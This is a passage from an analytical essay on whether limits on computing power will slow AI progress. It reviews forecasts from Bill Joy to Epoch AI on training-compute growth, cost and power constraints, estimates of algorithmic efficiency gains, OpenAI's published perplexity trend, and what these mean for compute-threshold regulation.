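Premise 2 holds that the relevant actors cannot obtain enough compute before some date. One argument for it is that computing power will soon grow more slowly. Forecasters first expected the laws of physics to slow this growth, and later expected limits on money, chip supply or electricity to do so.

### Bill Joy and the end of Moore's law

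Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, had helped design three microprocessor architectures. In the Wired magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote that until the year before, he had expected Moore's law to last only to about 2010, when chips would start to reach physical limits. He could not count on a new technology arriving in time to replace those chips. Intelligent machines had always seemed very far off to him, partly because the software he worked on was fragile and plainly could not think.

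Joy changed his mind in 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics had become practical. Molecular electronics builds circuits from individual atoms and molecules instead of transistors drawn on silicon with light. Joy concluded that Moore's law could continue for another thirty years. By 2030, he thought, factories could mass-produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, an increase of about twenty doublings, or one every 18 months. He thought that would be enough computing power for the robots Moravec and Kurzweil had described, and that someone might build an intelligent robot by 2030. He was very uncomfortable with the idea that his own work might help create "the technology that may replace our species."

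Joy had once let a technical obstacle put his worries about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms, to one side. He raised its ethical problems at a conference in 1989, but physicists then persuaded him that it might not work, or at least not soon, and he moved on to internet software. Ten years later, a single conversation with Hasslacher convinced him that the obstacle was gone, and he returned to the dangers. He didn't write that the 2010 limit had similarly reassured him about AI.

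Joy's prediction of how much computing power would grow was more accurate than his reason for it. A personal computer in 2000 performed roughly a billion operations a second. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs about 10^15 at 16-bit precision, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. That is the millionfold increase Joy predicted, eight years early, although the H100 is a data-center chip that costs far more than a home computer and does less precise arithmetic. Molecular electronics contributed nothing to the increase. Manufacturers still use light to pattern transistors on silicon. They kept shrinking the transistors after 2010, and they gained much of the rest of the increase by specializing chips for the arithmetic that graphics and neural networks use.

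Joy was wrong about who would be able to use the new technologies. He feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology more than nuclear weapons because he thought they would need no large facilities or rare materials, only knowledge. So far, this has not been true of the most capable AI. Training a frontier model takes a data center that few companies can afford, so the first developers have faced a scarcity that Joy did not expect, even though chips improved about as fast as he predicted.

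### The 3.4-month doubling

After 2012, the compute used for the largest AI training runs grew much faster than chips improved. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that it had doubled every 3.4 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year, and had grown more than 300,000-fold in total. Doubling every two years, as under Moore's law, would have produced a sevenfold increase. OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. In 2012, AlexNet trained on two graphics chips for five or six days. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) points out that by 2019 the image classifier NoisyStudent trained on about a thousand of Google's AI chips for six days.

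The same pattern holds over a longer period. AlexNet's training took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, and Grok 4's took a billion times as much. An H100 is about 630 times as fast as each of AlexNet's chips. If Grok 4 trained on chips about as fast as an H100, the remaining factor of 1.6 million came mostly from using more chips for longer.

Most of the growth came from buying more chips, so how long it could last depended largely on budgets. OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and physics would limit their efficiency, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. The world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware of all kinds, and OpenAI considered the absolute limits far away. It concluded that work on safety and misuse had to start immediately. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, told a committee of the US House of Representatives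 that he expected the trend to continue for five more years with existing hardware technology.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, disagreed and estimated when spending would reach its limit. The compute used in the largest experiments was growing tenfold a year, while the price of compute fell tenfold every four to twelve years. He calculated that the cost of the largest experiment therefore rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He estimated that the largest so far, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, cost about $10 million. The biggest technology companies might spend $20 billion on one experiment, about as much as their annual research budgets. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP, the same share it spent at the peak of the Manhattan Project. The companies would reach their limit in about four years and the government in five or six. Extraordinary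 progress in specialized chips might extend this to ten years.

The trend ended sooner than either Brockman or Carey's calculation suggested. Training AlphaGo Zero took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days in 2017 (a petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 10^20 operations). Training GPT-3 took 3,640 in 2020, only about twice as much after more than two years. Had the trend continued, compute would have grown several hundredfold in that time.

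Cost does not explain the break in the trend, since GPT-3 probably took less than $5 million to train. Carey had called his dates upper bounds and said the trend might end sooner if AI research proved less useful than expected. The trend may also never have been quite so steep. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates growth at four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024, which suggests that a few unusually large projects such as AlphaGo Zero made early growth look faster than it was.

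### Pricing the next step

Neural networks had run short of computing power before. In 1960 Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network called the perceptron, warned that as a network's connections multiplied, the burden on a digital computer "soon becomes excessive", as quoted by Thompson and colleagues. Researchers largely abandoned neural networks later that decade, partly because computers were too weak for them.

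To find out whether this could happen again, Thompson and colleagues collected 1,058 papers on tasks such as image classification and translation and compared each system's error rate with the compute it used. On ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, they found that compute rose with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error rate would take 2^9, or about 500, times as much compute. In theory, the best such flexible models could do was the fourth power, or 16 times as much. A cruder measure, based on the hardware each team had used, gave an exponent of about 14. By that measure, reducing the error rate from 11.5 to 5 percent would take 100,000 times as much compute, or about 10^28 FLOP, and cost $100 billion. They considered such costs prohibitive and concluded that deep learning could not reach these targets "along current trends". Performance would stagnate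 unless researchers found much more efficient methods.

This forecast was conditional, and researchers did find more efficient methods. But developers are also on course to use 10^28 FLOP, the amount of compute that Thompson and colleagues thought nobody would pay for. That is only twenty times as much as Grok 4 used, and at fivefold annual growth a training run would reach it in 2027. It should also cost much less than they projected, about $7 billion at the 2024 rental price that Heim and Koessler give.

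In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, calculated what it would cost to sustain the 3.4-month doubling. The largest training run would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility ($3.5 billion) by October 2022, as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, and more than the American GDP by June 2026. Even if the compute a dollar bought doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027.

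Lohn and Musser correctly expected the trend to break within two or three years at the latest, and suspected that it already had. They estimated that a model with a trillion parameters would take 42,000 petaflop/s-days to train, while the trend implied a training run of just over a million by the end of 2021. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* also describes slower growth in the early 2020s and apparently weakening demand for the largest models.

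They were less successful in predicting what would follow. They expected researchers to rely somewhat less on scale and more on better algorithms and narrower applications, and advised governments to invest in talented people instead of simply outspending rivals on compute. But training runs close to some of the sizes they considered happened within a few years. They estimated that a successor to GPT-3 a hundred times its size would need 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The next year, OpenAI released GPT-4, trained with about half that much. They calculated that training a model with 100 trillion parameters would take 83,000 chips running for a year and cost over $2 billion, which they thought a nation-state could afford. Such a run would use roughly 4 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly less than xAI, a private company, used for Grok 4 in 2025.

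Lohn and Musser also suspected that the main obstacle might be coordinating the chips. The largest models no longer fit on one chip, so chips have to exchange intermediate results throughout training, and when there are enough of them, they sit idle much of the time waiting for data. Some experts doubted that developers could spread models like GPT-3 over many more chips. Nvidia and Microsoft had used 4,480 chips for their largest model in 2021, but Meta used 16,000 much faster ones for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

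By 2024, policy researchers' expectations had shifted. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, projected that effective compute could reach about a million times GPT-4's with private funding alone and no fundamental breakthroughs in chip design.

The end of the 3.4-month doubling delayed large increases in compute only slightly. By the formula in the first section, a millionfold increase takes just under six years with a 3.4-month doubling, 8.6 years at fivefold annual growth, and forty years at the two-year doubling of Moore's law. Forecasters who predicted a slowdown were right, but anyone who expected a return to Moore's law would have overestimated the time to a millionfold increase by three decades.

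### Power, chips and memory

By 2024, the largest training runs had grown enough for physical supply to matter as much as price. Epoch AI examined whether compute could continue to grow about fourfold a year until 2030, which would mean a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. It estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow:

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
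|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips for training | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays between successive operations | not applicable | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI expected electricity to run short first. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 27 megawatts, and a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need 5,000 times as much computation. But by 2030, chips should do about four times as much work per watt, less precise arithmetic should double that, and runs should last about three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. The largest industrial sites, such as aluminum smelters,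 use about 1 gigawatt.

The next constraint was chips. The bottleneck was the capacity to package processors and to make high-bandwidth memory (the stacks of fast memory that sit next to an AI processor and supply it with data), not the production of the processors themselves. A memory shortage could therefore hold up AI even if factories could produce enough processors.

Companies have responded to these limits mostly by spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's data centers grew from 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Outside forecasters expect five or six by the end of 2026. Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent xAI's older data center in Memphis and part of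 the newer one, more than it had spent on all its compute in 2025. A developer can now build a gigawatt-scale data center in about two years. The largest known site, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40 percent of its rated speed, it would need a little over six months to complete the 10^28 FLOP that Thompson and colleagues priced at $100 billion.

Supply still falls short of demand. The price of renting an AI chip rose about 30 percent in early 2026, and Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the text that models process and produce, was growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. But the total amount of compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

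Some researchers think physics will stop the growth after all. Tim Dettmers, who works on efficient AI at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued this in a late 2025 essay, "Why AGI Will Not Happen". In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), he argues that the obstacle is moving data. Processors and memory are separate, so every number has to travel between them, and a processor that calculates faster than its memory can deliver numbers sits idle. Adding arithmetic units does not relieve this problem, which is known as the von Neumann bottleneck.

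Dan Fu, a computer scientist at Together AI, which sells computing for AI, replied that developers leave much of the capacity of existing chips unused. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes his view that designing software and hardware together could improve performance by another order of magnitude. The two positions are partly compatible, because some capacity goes unused while chips wait for data. They differ on how much of that waiting engineers can eliminate.

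The evidence so far doesn't suggest that growth is about to stop. In 2022, Lohn and Musser noted that a dollar bought barely more full-precision computation than in 2017, and that the gains from reducing precision were nearly exhausted. Since 2023, however, performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year. Epoch AI says this growth came in spurts, with almost none until mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling when Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived. These figures don't refute Dettmers, because a chip's rated speed doesn't account for delays in getting data from memory.

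A better test of his argument may come soon. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that moving data within and between chips would start to limit training runs beyond 2 × 10^28 FLOP, unless developers could process much more text in parallel at each step. At the current growth rate, a run would reach that level, forty times Grok 4's training compute, in late 2027.

### Growth in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every five months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four- to sixfold a year. The first model above 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025, and Grok 4 used about five times that amount a few months later. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year.

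The most recent part of this trend is uncertain because the leading companies rarely disclose their training compute. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates about 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos, which is somewhat below the trend but has a wide margin of error. Another forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, projects growth from 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026 to 2 × 10^28 in 2028, or about fourfold a year.

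A shortage of chips cannot fully explain why training runs are no larger. The AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s. At 40 percent of their rated speed, they could have repeated Grok 4's training in less than a day. Companies use most of their compute for other things, including serving customers and running experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that developers want to be sure they have the right methods before committing to a long, expensive run. They have some reason for caution, since Grok 4 was not markedly better than models that used less pretraining compute.

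Training runs will probably stop getting longer soon, which would remove one source of growth in training compute. Their length has grown about 1.4-fold a year, but Epoch AI thinks it makes little economic sense to train for more than about nine months, a limit that developers should reach around 2027. Without longer runs, the fivefold annual growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but they would then reach the limit of the total chip supply sooner.

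OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples. They reach about 40 percent in two and a half years and 80 percent in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry builds data centers.

Companies are on course to invest nearly $1 trillion in AI chips and data centers in 2026, about 3 percent of American GDP. This matches OpenAI's 2018 figure for the whole world's hardware budget, which seemed far away at the time. For the amount of computing power added each year to keep quadrupling while chips improve 1.49-fold a year, investment would have to grow 2.7-fold annually. Starting from $1 trillion, it would exceed $7 trillion after two years, more than a fifth of today's American GDP. Epoch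 AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

The argument from cost is therefore much stronger now than when Carey, and separately Lohn and Musser, made it. They extrapolated from training runs that cost a few million dollars, when companies could still increase their spending many times over. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that spending on compute also produces better algorithms. If they are right, slower growth in compute spending would also slow algorithmic progress.

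Even so, Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop. If investment stayed at $1 trillion a year, companies would still add more and better chips each year. A millionfold increase on a fixed budget would take 35 years, as calculated in the first section, but about nine years if better methods also continued to reduce the compute needed by a factor of three each year.

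## How the compute needed for a given capability has fallen

Better methods account for the whole difference between the 35-year and nine-year waits. The nine-year figure assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, but published estimates range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold. All of these estimates contradict the strict form of the fixed-requirement assumption, but they don't settle whether R falls slowly enough to plan around.

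### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much training compute models from different years need to reach the same performance. They plot performance against training compute for each year's models and draw a curve through the points. The later curve usually lies further to the left because newer methods reach the same level with less compute, and the horizontal gap between the curves is the gain. For example, if models needed 10^23 FLOP to reach some score in 2020 and 10^22 in 2022, methods improved tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

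A single year rarely offers enough models for a reliable curve. Ho and colleagues therefore pooled 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted one formula to all of them. It is the scaling law from the first section, with two added factors that grow over time:

L = E + A/(N × e^(at))^α + B/(D × e^(bt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates at which better methods make parameters (N) and training text (D) more useful. As t increases, a developer can reach the same loss with N smaller by a factor of e^(at) and D smaller by a factor of e^(bt). Training compute is about 6ND, so the compute needed for that loss shrinks by a factor of e^((a+b)t) and halves every ln(2)/(a + b) years.

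*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools several estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability has fallen. Its fitted halving time is 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold fall each year, usually rounded to threefold, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold each year.

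Other evidence suggests similar rates. In the same pool of estimates, the compute needed for a given accuracy on ImageNet halves every 9 months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell 3.2-fold per year for models whose parameters anyone can download.

Ho's formula assumes that methods improve at a constant rate, so it spreads a sudden jump, such as the arrival of the transformer, over many years. It also treats the size of a training run as unrelated to the quality of the methods. If developers give their largest budgets to methods that already look promising, good methods and large runs will tend to appear together in the data, and the fit can attribute the effect of one to the other.

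### From threefold to sixtyfold

A more direct approach is to find a newer model that matches an older one with less compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on a common scale, Ho and four co-authors found yearly reductions of between 2 and 400 times, with a median of around 10. They had few cases and considered the method quite unreliable. Its estimates can be far off when two models come out close together. If a model matched one released a month earlier with a fifth of the compute, the method would give an improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million times, per year.

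Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, studied models from 2023 to 2025. He selected those that set a new record for training efficiency when they came out and fitted a line to them. By this measure, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of between 16 and 60 each year. He calls this catch-up progress because it concerns matching a capability that an earlier model already had.

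Much of the gap between threefold and sixtyfold comes from what each estimate includes. Ho and colleagues measured pretraining only, and their data end in 2023. Scher's figures include post-training (the reinforcement learning and other training that follows pretraining) and cover the two years when developers learned to use it to make models reason at length. Longer reasoning raised scores a great deal for little extra training compute, so it looks like a very steep fall in the compute required. Part of this reduction only moves compute from training to use, because a model that reasons at length uses more compute every time it answers.

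Benchmark scores can also overstate the ability of newer models. Developers may tune a model to a well-known test, and the longer a test has existed, the more likely its questions are to appear in training text. A trend line through the record holders will also be steeper than one through typical models if unusually efficient developers set the later records.

How much of this decline to count depends on the purpose. An estimate of the compute needed to build a dangerous model should include gains from post-training, because they do reduce the compute required. It should exclude gains from tuning to a test, because memorizing science questions doesn't make a model better at science.

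In February 2026, Anson Ho returned to the subject in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He concluded that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, "possibly even ten times or more", but that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. He also suspects that most of the progress may come from better training data, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misleading name for it. If so, the gains could spread more slowly, because competitors can copy an algorithm from a published paper but usually can't copy a private dataset.

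### Gains that appear mainly at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trained small models with and without various innovations and measured how much compute each one saved. At the level of performance a transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, all the innovations they tested together reduced the compute needed by only about 7.9-fold compared with an LSTM, whereas the estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain over a decade.

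The two results are compatible if the most important innovations save more compute as training runs get larger. The transformer is one of these, and another is a change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. Around 2020 they used most of any extra compute to add parameters, following scaling laws published by Kaplan and others at OpenAI. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that a smaller model trained on more text would do better for the same compute. These two changes account for most of the measured gains at the scale of 2023. The other innovations together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, according to *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the MIT group's summary.

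For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better methods may have cut the compute needed only 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year. Moore's law would have improved hardware 32-fold over the same decade. If so, small developers benefit less from better methods than large ones do, and R would fall more slowly for the developers governments find hardest to monitor.

This is some comfort, but 10^16 FLOP is an extremely small training run. An A100 at full rated speed finishes it in 32 seconds. At the 2024 rental price that Heim and Koessler used, $70,000 buys 10^23 FLOP, ten million times as much. The transformer's advantage is much larger at that scale. The finding is more useful as a warning against long extrapolations. If the savings shrink along with the training run, R should fall more slowly the lower it gets, so we can't calculate when a laptop will be enough by assuming a constant threefold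 decline each year.

The lowest annual estimate comes from the same research program. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts algorithmic progress at around 1.6-fold a year for a fixed dataset and model size. This estimate excludes gains from better data or from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

The MIT findings also suggest that some of the apparent algorithmic progress over time comes from increases in scale. If the transformer saved more compute each year mainly because training runs kept growing, slower growth in compute would also slow measured algorithmic progress.

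### The sudden drop in OpenAI's loss

All of these estimates use data from before 2026. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's base models (its models before post-training) in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that most other techniques only harness the intelligence a model acquires by learning to predict text, and proposed that developers use loss as a shared measure for safety standards.

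The scores are log-perplexities, another name for the loss. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens in a test text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score zero. OpenAI's test text was code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

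Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, now works at METR, which evaluates AI models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, a sevenfold acceleration. This means that the typical probability a model assigned to the right token rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and about 17 percent a year after it. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR now gives a range of roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article.

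We can't conclude from these data that R is also falling seven times faster, because OpenAI plotted loss against the date and did not disclose how much compute each model took. If OpenAI trained much larger models in 2026, its loss would have dropped even with unchanged methods, and R would have stayed the same. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would also help test premise 3.

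In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a mostly mundane explanation. gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that Greg Brockman then described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research it had accumulated and scaled up on hardware it already had, which is a small example of a compute overhang. The sharp bend in the curve would then reflect OpenAI's schedule more than the speed of research. Since late 2022, the loss has fallen by an average of somewhat under 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate.

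The earlier part of the curve fits this explanation. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. It also says OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens, which would distort comparisons with its oldest models. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test text was small.

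Anthropic's data are weak evidence against an explanation specific to OpenAI. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December 2026, and METR found that this curve also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly. Anthropic's loss had already been declining before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. The companies used different test texts, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

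### What loss shows about capability

Over long periods, models with lower loss have also performed better on real tasks. Over shorter periods, OpenAI's models have sometimes improved in loss without a matching improvement in ability, and sometimes the reverse. From 2023 to late 2025 their loss hardly changed, yet they became much more capable, mainly because of post-training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on several measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a set of programming tasks that gives a model only five attempts and no external tools.

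Then in 2026 the loss fell sharply, and this time the general measures of capability showed no matching break. Techkoll reports a possible explanation from three METR researchers, which is that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, and the capability indices don't limit that output. On this account, a model can improve on the indices with little change in its loss, and OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much of their capability comes from low loss and how much from using additional output well.

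Nobody can yet tell from a model's loss which abilities it will have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. So even a perfect record of loss and compute would show only how quickly the compute needed to reach a given loss is falling. To find R for a dangerous capability, someone would still have to work out how accurate a model's predictions must be, and how much post-training and reasoning it needs, to have that capability.

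### How quickly a fixed line erodes

If R shrinks by a factor of *a* each year, as in the waiting-time formula, it takes ln(10)/ln(*a*) years to fall tenfold. The table starts from a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP.

| Annual fall | Basis | Time for a tenfold fall | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 4.9 years | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
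| 10-fold | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1 year | 10^23 |
| 16-fold | Scher, low end | 10 months | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| 60-fold | Scher, high end | 7 months | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The last row is hard to believe as a forecast. A single A100 could perform 4.6 × 10^20 operations in under three weeks, and at 2024 rental prices the run would cost about $320 instead of $70 million. Scher measured this rate over roughly two years that included the introduction of reasoning models, which can happen only once. The rate still matters for setting a threshold, because two years of very fast progress can make the threshold obsolete even if a slow decade follows.

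If the compute needed fell by a factor of three each year and chip prices stayed the same, the same run would cost about $2.6 million after three years. If compute per dollar also kept growing 1.49-fold a year, it would cost under $800,000. Most individuals still couldn't afford that, but many companies, universities and criminal organizations could.

Suppose a government is fairly sure that a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP and, to be careful, sets its threshold at 10^25. The tenfold margin lasts 2.1 years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and seven months if it falls sixtyfold. Setting the threshold at 10^24 instead would double those times and cover many more models. No fixed threshold lasts indefinitely, and uncertainty about the rate makes it difficult to schedule a revision.

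Barnett (2026), who cites the range of threefold to sixtyfold in *The Closing Window*, describes two consequences for a government that prohibits training above a threshold. The government has to keep lowering the permitted size of a training run in the data centers it monitors. Covert sites outside them, like those that worry Scher and Thiergart, can be ever smaller, and lowering the threshold does nothing to stop them. Barnett thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible at some point, for example if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

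### Reasoning at inference time

A developer can also get more capability from the same amount of pretraining by letting the model reason for longer. The standard example is o1, an early reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. Epoch AI, in an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, compares o1 with GPT-4o, which it was probably based on. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and the version of o1 that reasons longest scored 77 percent. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, the scores were 50 and 95 percent.

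OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step, and let it use more compute on each question. The reinforcement learning probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and Epoch AI estimates that adding that much pretraining instead would have barely improved the scores. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, got a similar result with R1-Zero, whose score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent with reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

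Some of this gain came easily because reasoning training started from a small base. Its compute was growing tenfold every three to five months in 2025 and soon caught up with that of pretraining. Ord (2025) writes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining, without a large improvement in performance. As a developer uses more compute for reasoning training, its total training compute rises, and a threshold that counts both stages will include the increase.

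Counts of training FLOP leave out inference compute. Ord cites research suggesting that a tenfold increase in inference compute on a task improves performance about as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pretraining compute. At those rates, a model trained with a tenth of the compute could match a larger one by using 10 to 125 times as much inference compute. The gains often level off after inference compute has increased by a few factors of ten, so it can't replace training entirely.

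The user also needs that compute for every task. Ord notes that if a model needs a hundred times as much compute to run, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. This makes a stolen model less attractive to someone who wants to run a large business on it, but someone who wants help with one attack may need only a few answers. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, according to Barnett, but running it takes only a few. A hundredfold increase would raise that to a few hundred. Scarcity that prevents mass use may therefore do little to prevent rare but very harmful uses.

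### Distillation from a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Ordinary training text shows only which token came next, while the teacher supplies scores for all the tokens that might have come next, so the student learns more from each example. DistilBERT was an early case, compressed from Google's language model BERT. Epoch AI reports that the compressed model kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute.

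If that ratio held for a frontier model, a student model distilled from a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP would need only 3 × 10^24 FLOP. DistilBERT is small and old, so the ratio is only illustrative, but large developers also use distillation. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models partly by distilling the much larger Behemoth.

The total compute behind a student model includes the compute used to train the teacher and to produce the teacher's scores. Because someone has to train the teacher beforehand, distillation lowers R for followers but does little for whoever is trying to reach a capability first. It also helps explain why Scher's catch-up rate is so high, since developers catching up can learn from models that the pioneers didn't have.

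A developer without access to a teacher model's internal scores can train on text that the teacher model generates. Microsoft trained phi-4 on material generated by GPT-4o, and producing this synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. The EU's AI Act counts compute used to produce synthetic data toward a model's total, but President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, now rescinded, did not.

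### Who benefits from better methods

These improvements help small developers, but large developers can use them too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of reducing the compute needed for training. The access effect is that more people can reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that everybody can reach a higher level with the compute they already have. The developers with the most compute can therefore move further ahead, so new capabilities, including dangerous ones, may still appear first in the largest training runs.

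Suppose a leading company can use 10^26 FLOP and a follower can use 10^24, and the leader has just trained a model with some dangerous capability. If neither gets more compute, the follower has to wait until the compute needed for that capability falls a hundredfold, which takes 4.2 years at threefold annual progress and a little over a year at sixtyfold. During that time, the leader's effective compute also grows a hundredfold, so when the follower reaches the capability, the leader is already working at a level where nobody has experience. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare for the follower's model, but the leader still reaches the capability first.

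The MIT findings strengthen this argument, because methods that save more compute at larger scale help leading developers more than those behind them. Epoch AI also thinks frontier capabilities will probably keep appearing in the models trained with the most compute, even though training compute has become a worse guide to what a particular model can do. This supports using compute to decide which models to examine first.

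The order could still change if someone with little compute found a much more efficient method that the leaders did not have. Google, which had plenty of compute, developed the transformer and published it, but the next such method may not come from a large company. Leaders also don't always use the compute they have, as OpenAI's two slow years of pretraining suggest.

Older AI capabilities have become accessible very quickly. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of using AI models was falling 13-fold a year. Cheaper chips and better methods both contribute to this fall. If a dangerous capability followed the same path, a use that cost $1 million when it first appeared would cost about $6,000 two years later. The first sign of the danger would have come from the largest training runs, but two years later the danger would no longer be confined to the companies that could afford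 such runs.

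## Whether limited compute keeps AI progress slow enough to steer

Whether limited compute will give institutions time to react depends on what holds back the leading developers. If they are short of hardware, they can improve their systems only as fast as new chips arrive, but if they lack ideas instead, a single good one could let them make large advances on chips they already have.

### Why a later breakthrough could be more sudden

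In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Shulman and Sandberg examined a forecast that Moravec and others had made in various forms. Under this forecast, computers more powerful than the brain would become cheap within several decades, and the software for human-level AI would probably follow within two decades, so such AI would probably exist before 2060. Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarized their conclusion that any period of explosive change set off by AI is likely to be slower and more predictable if it comes early than if it comes late.

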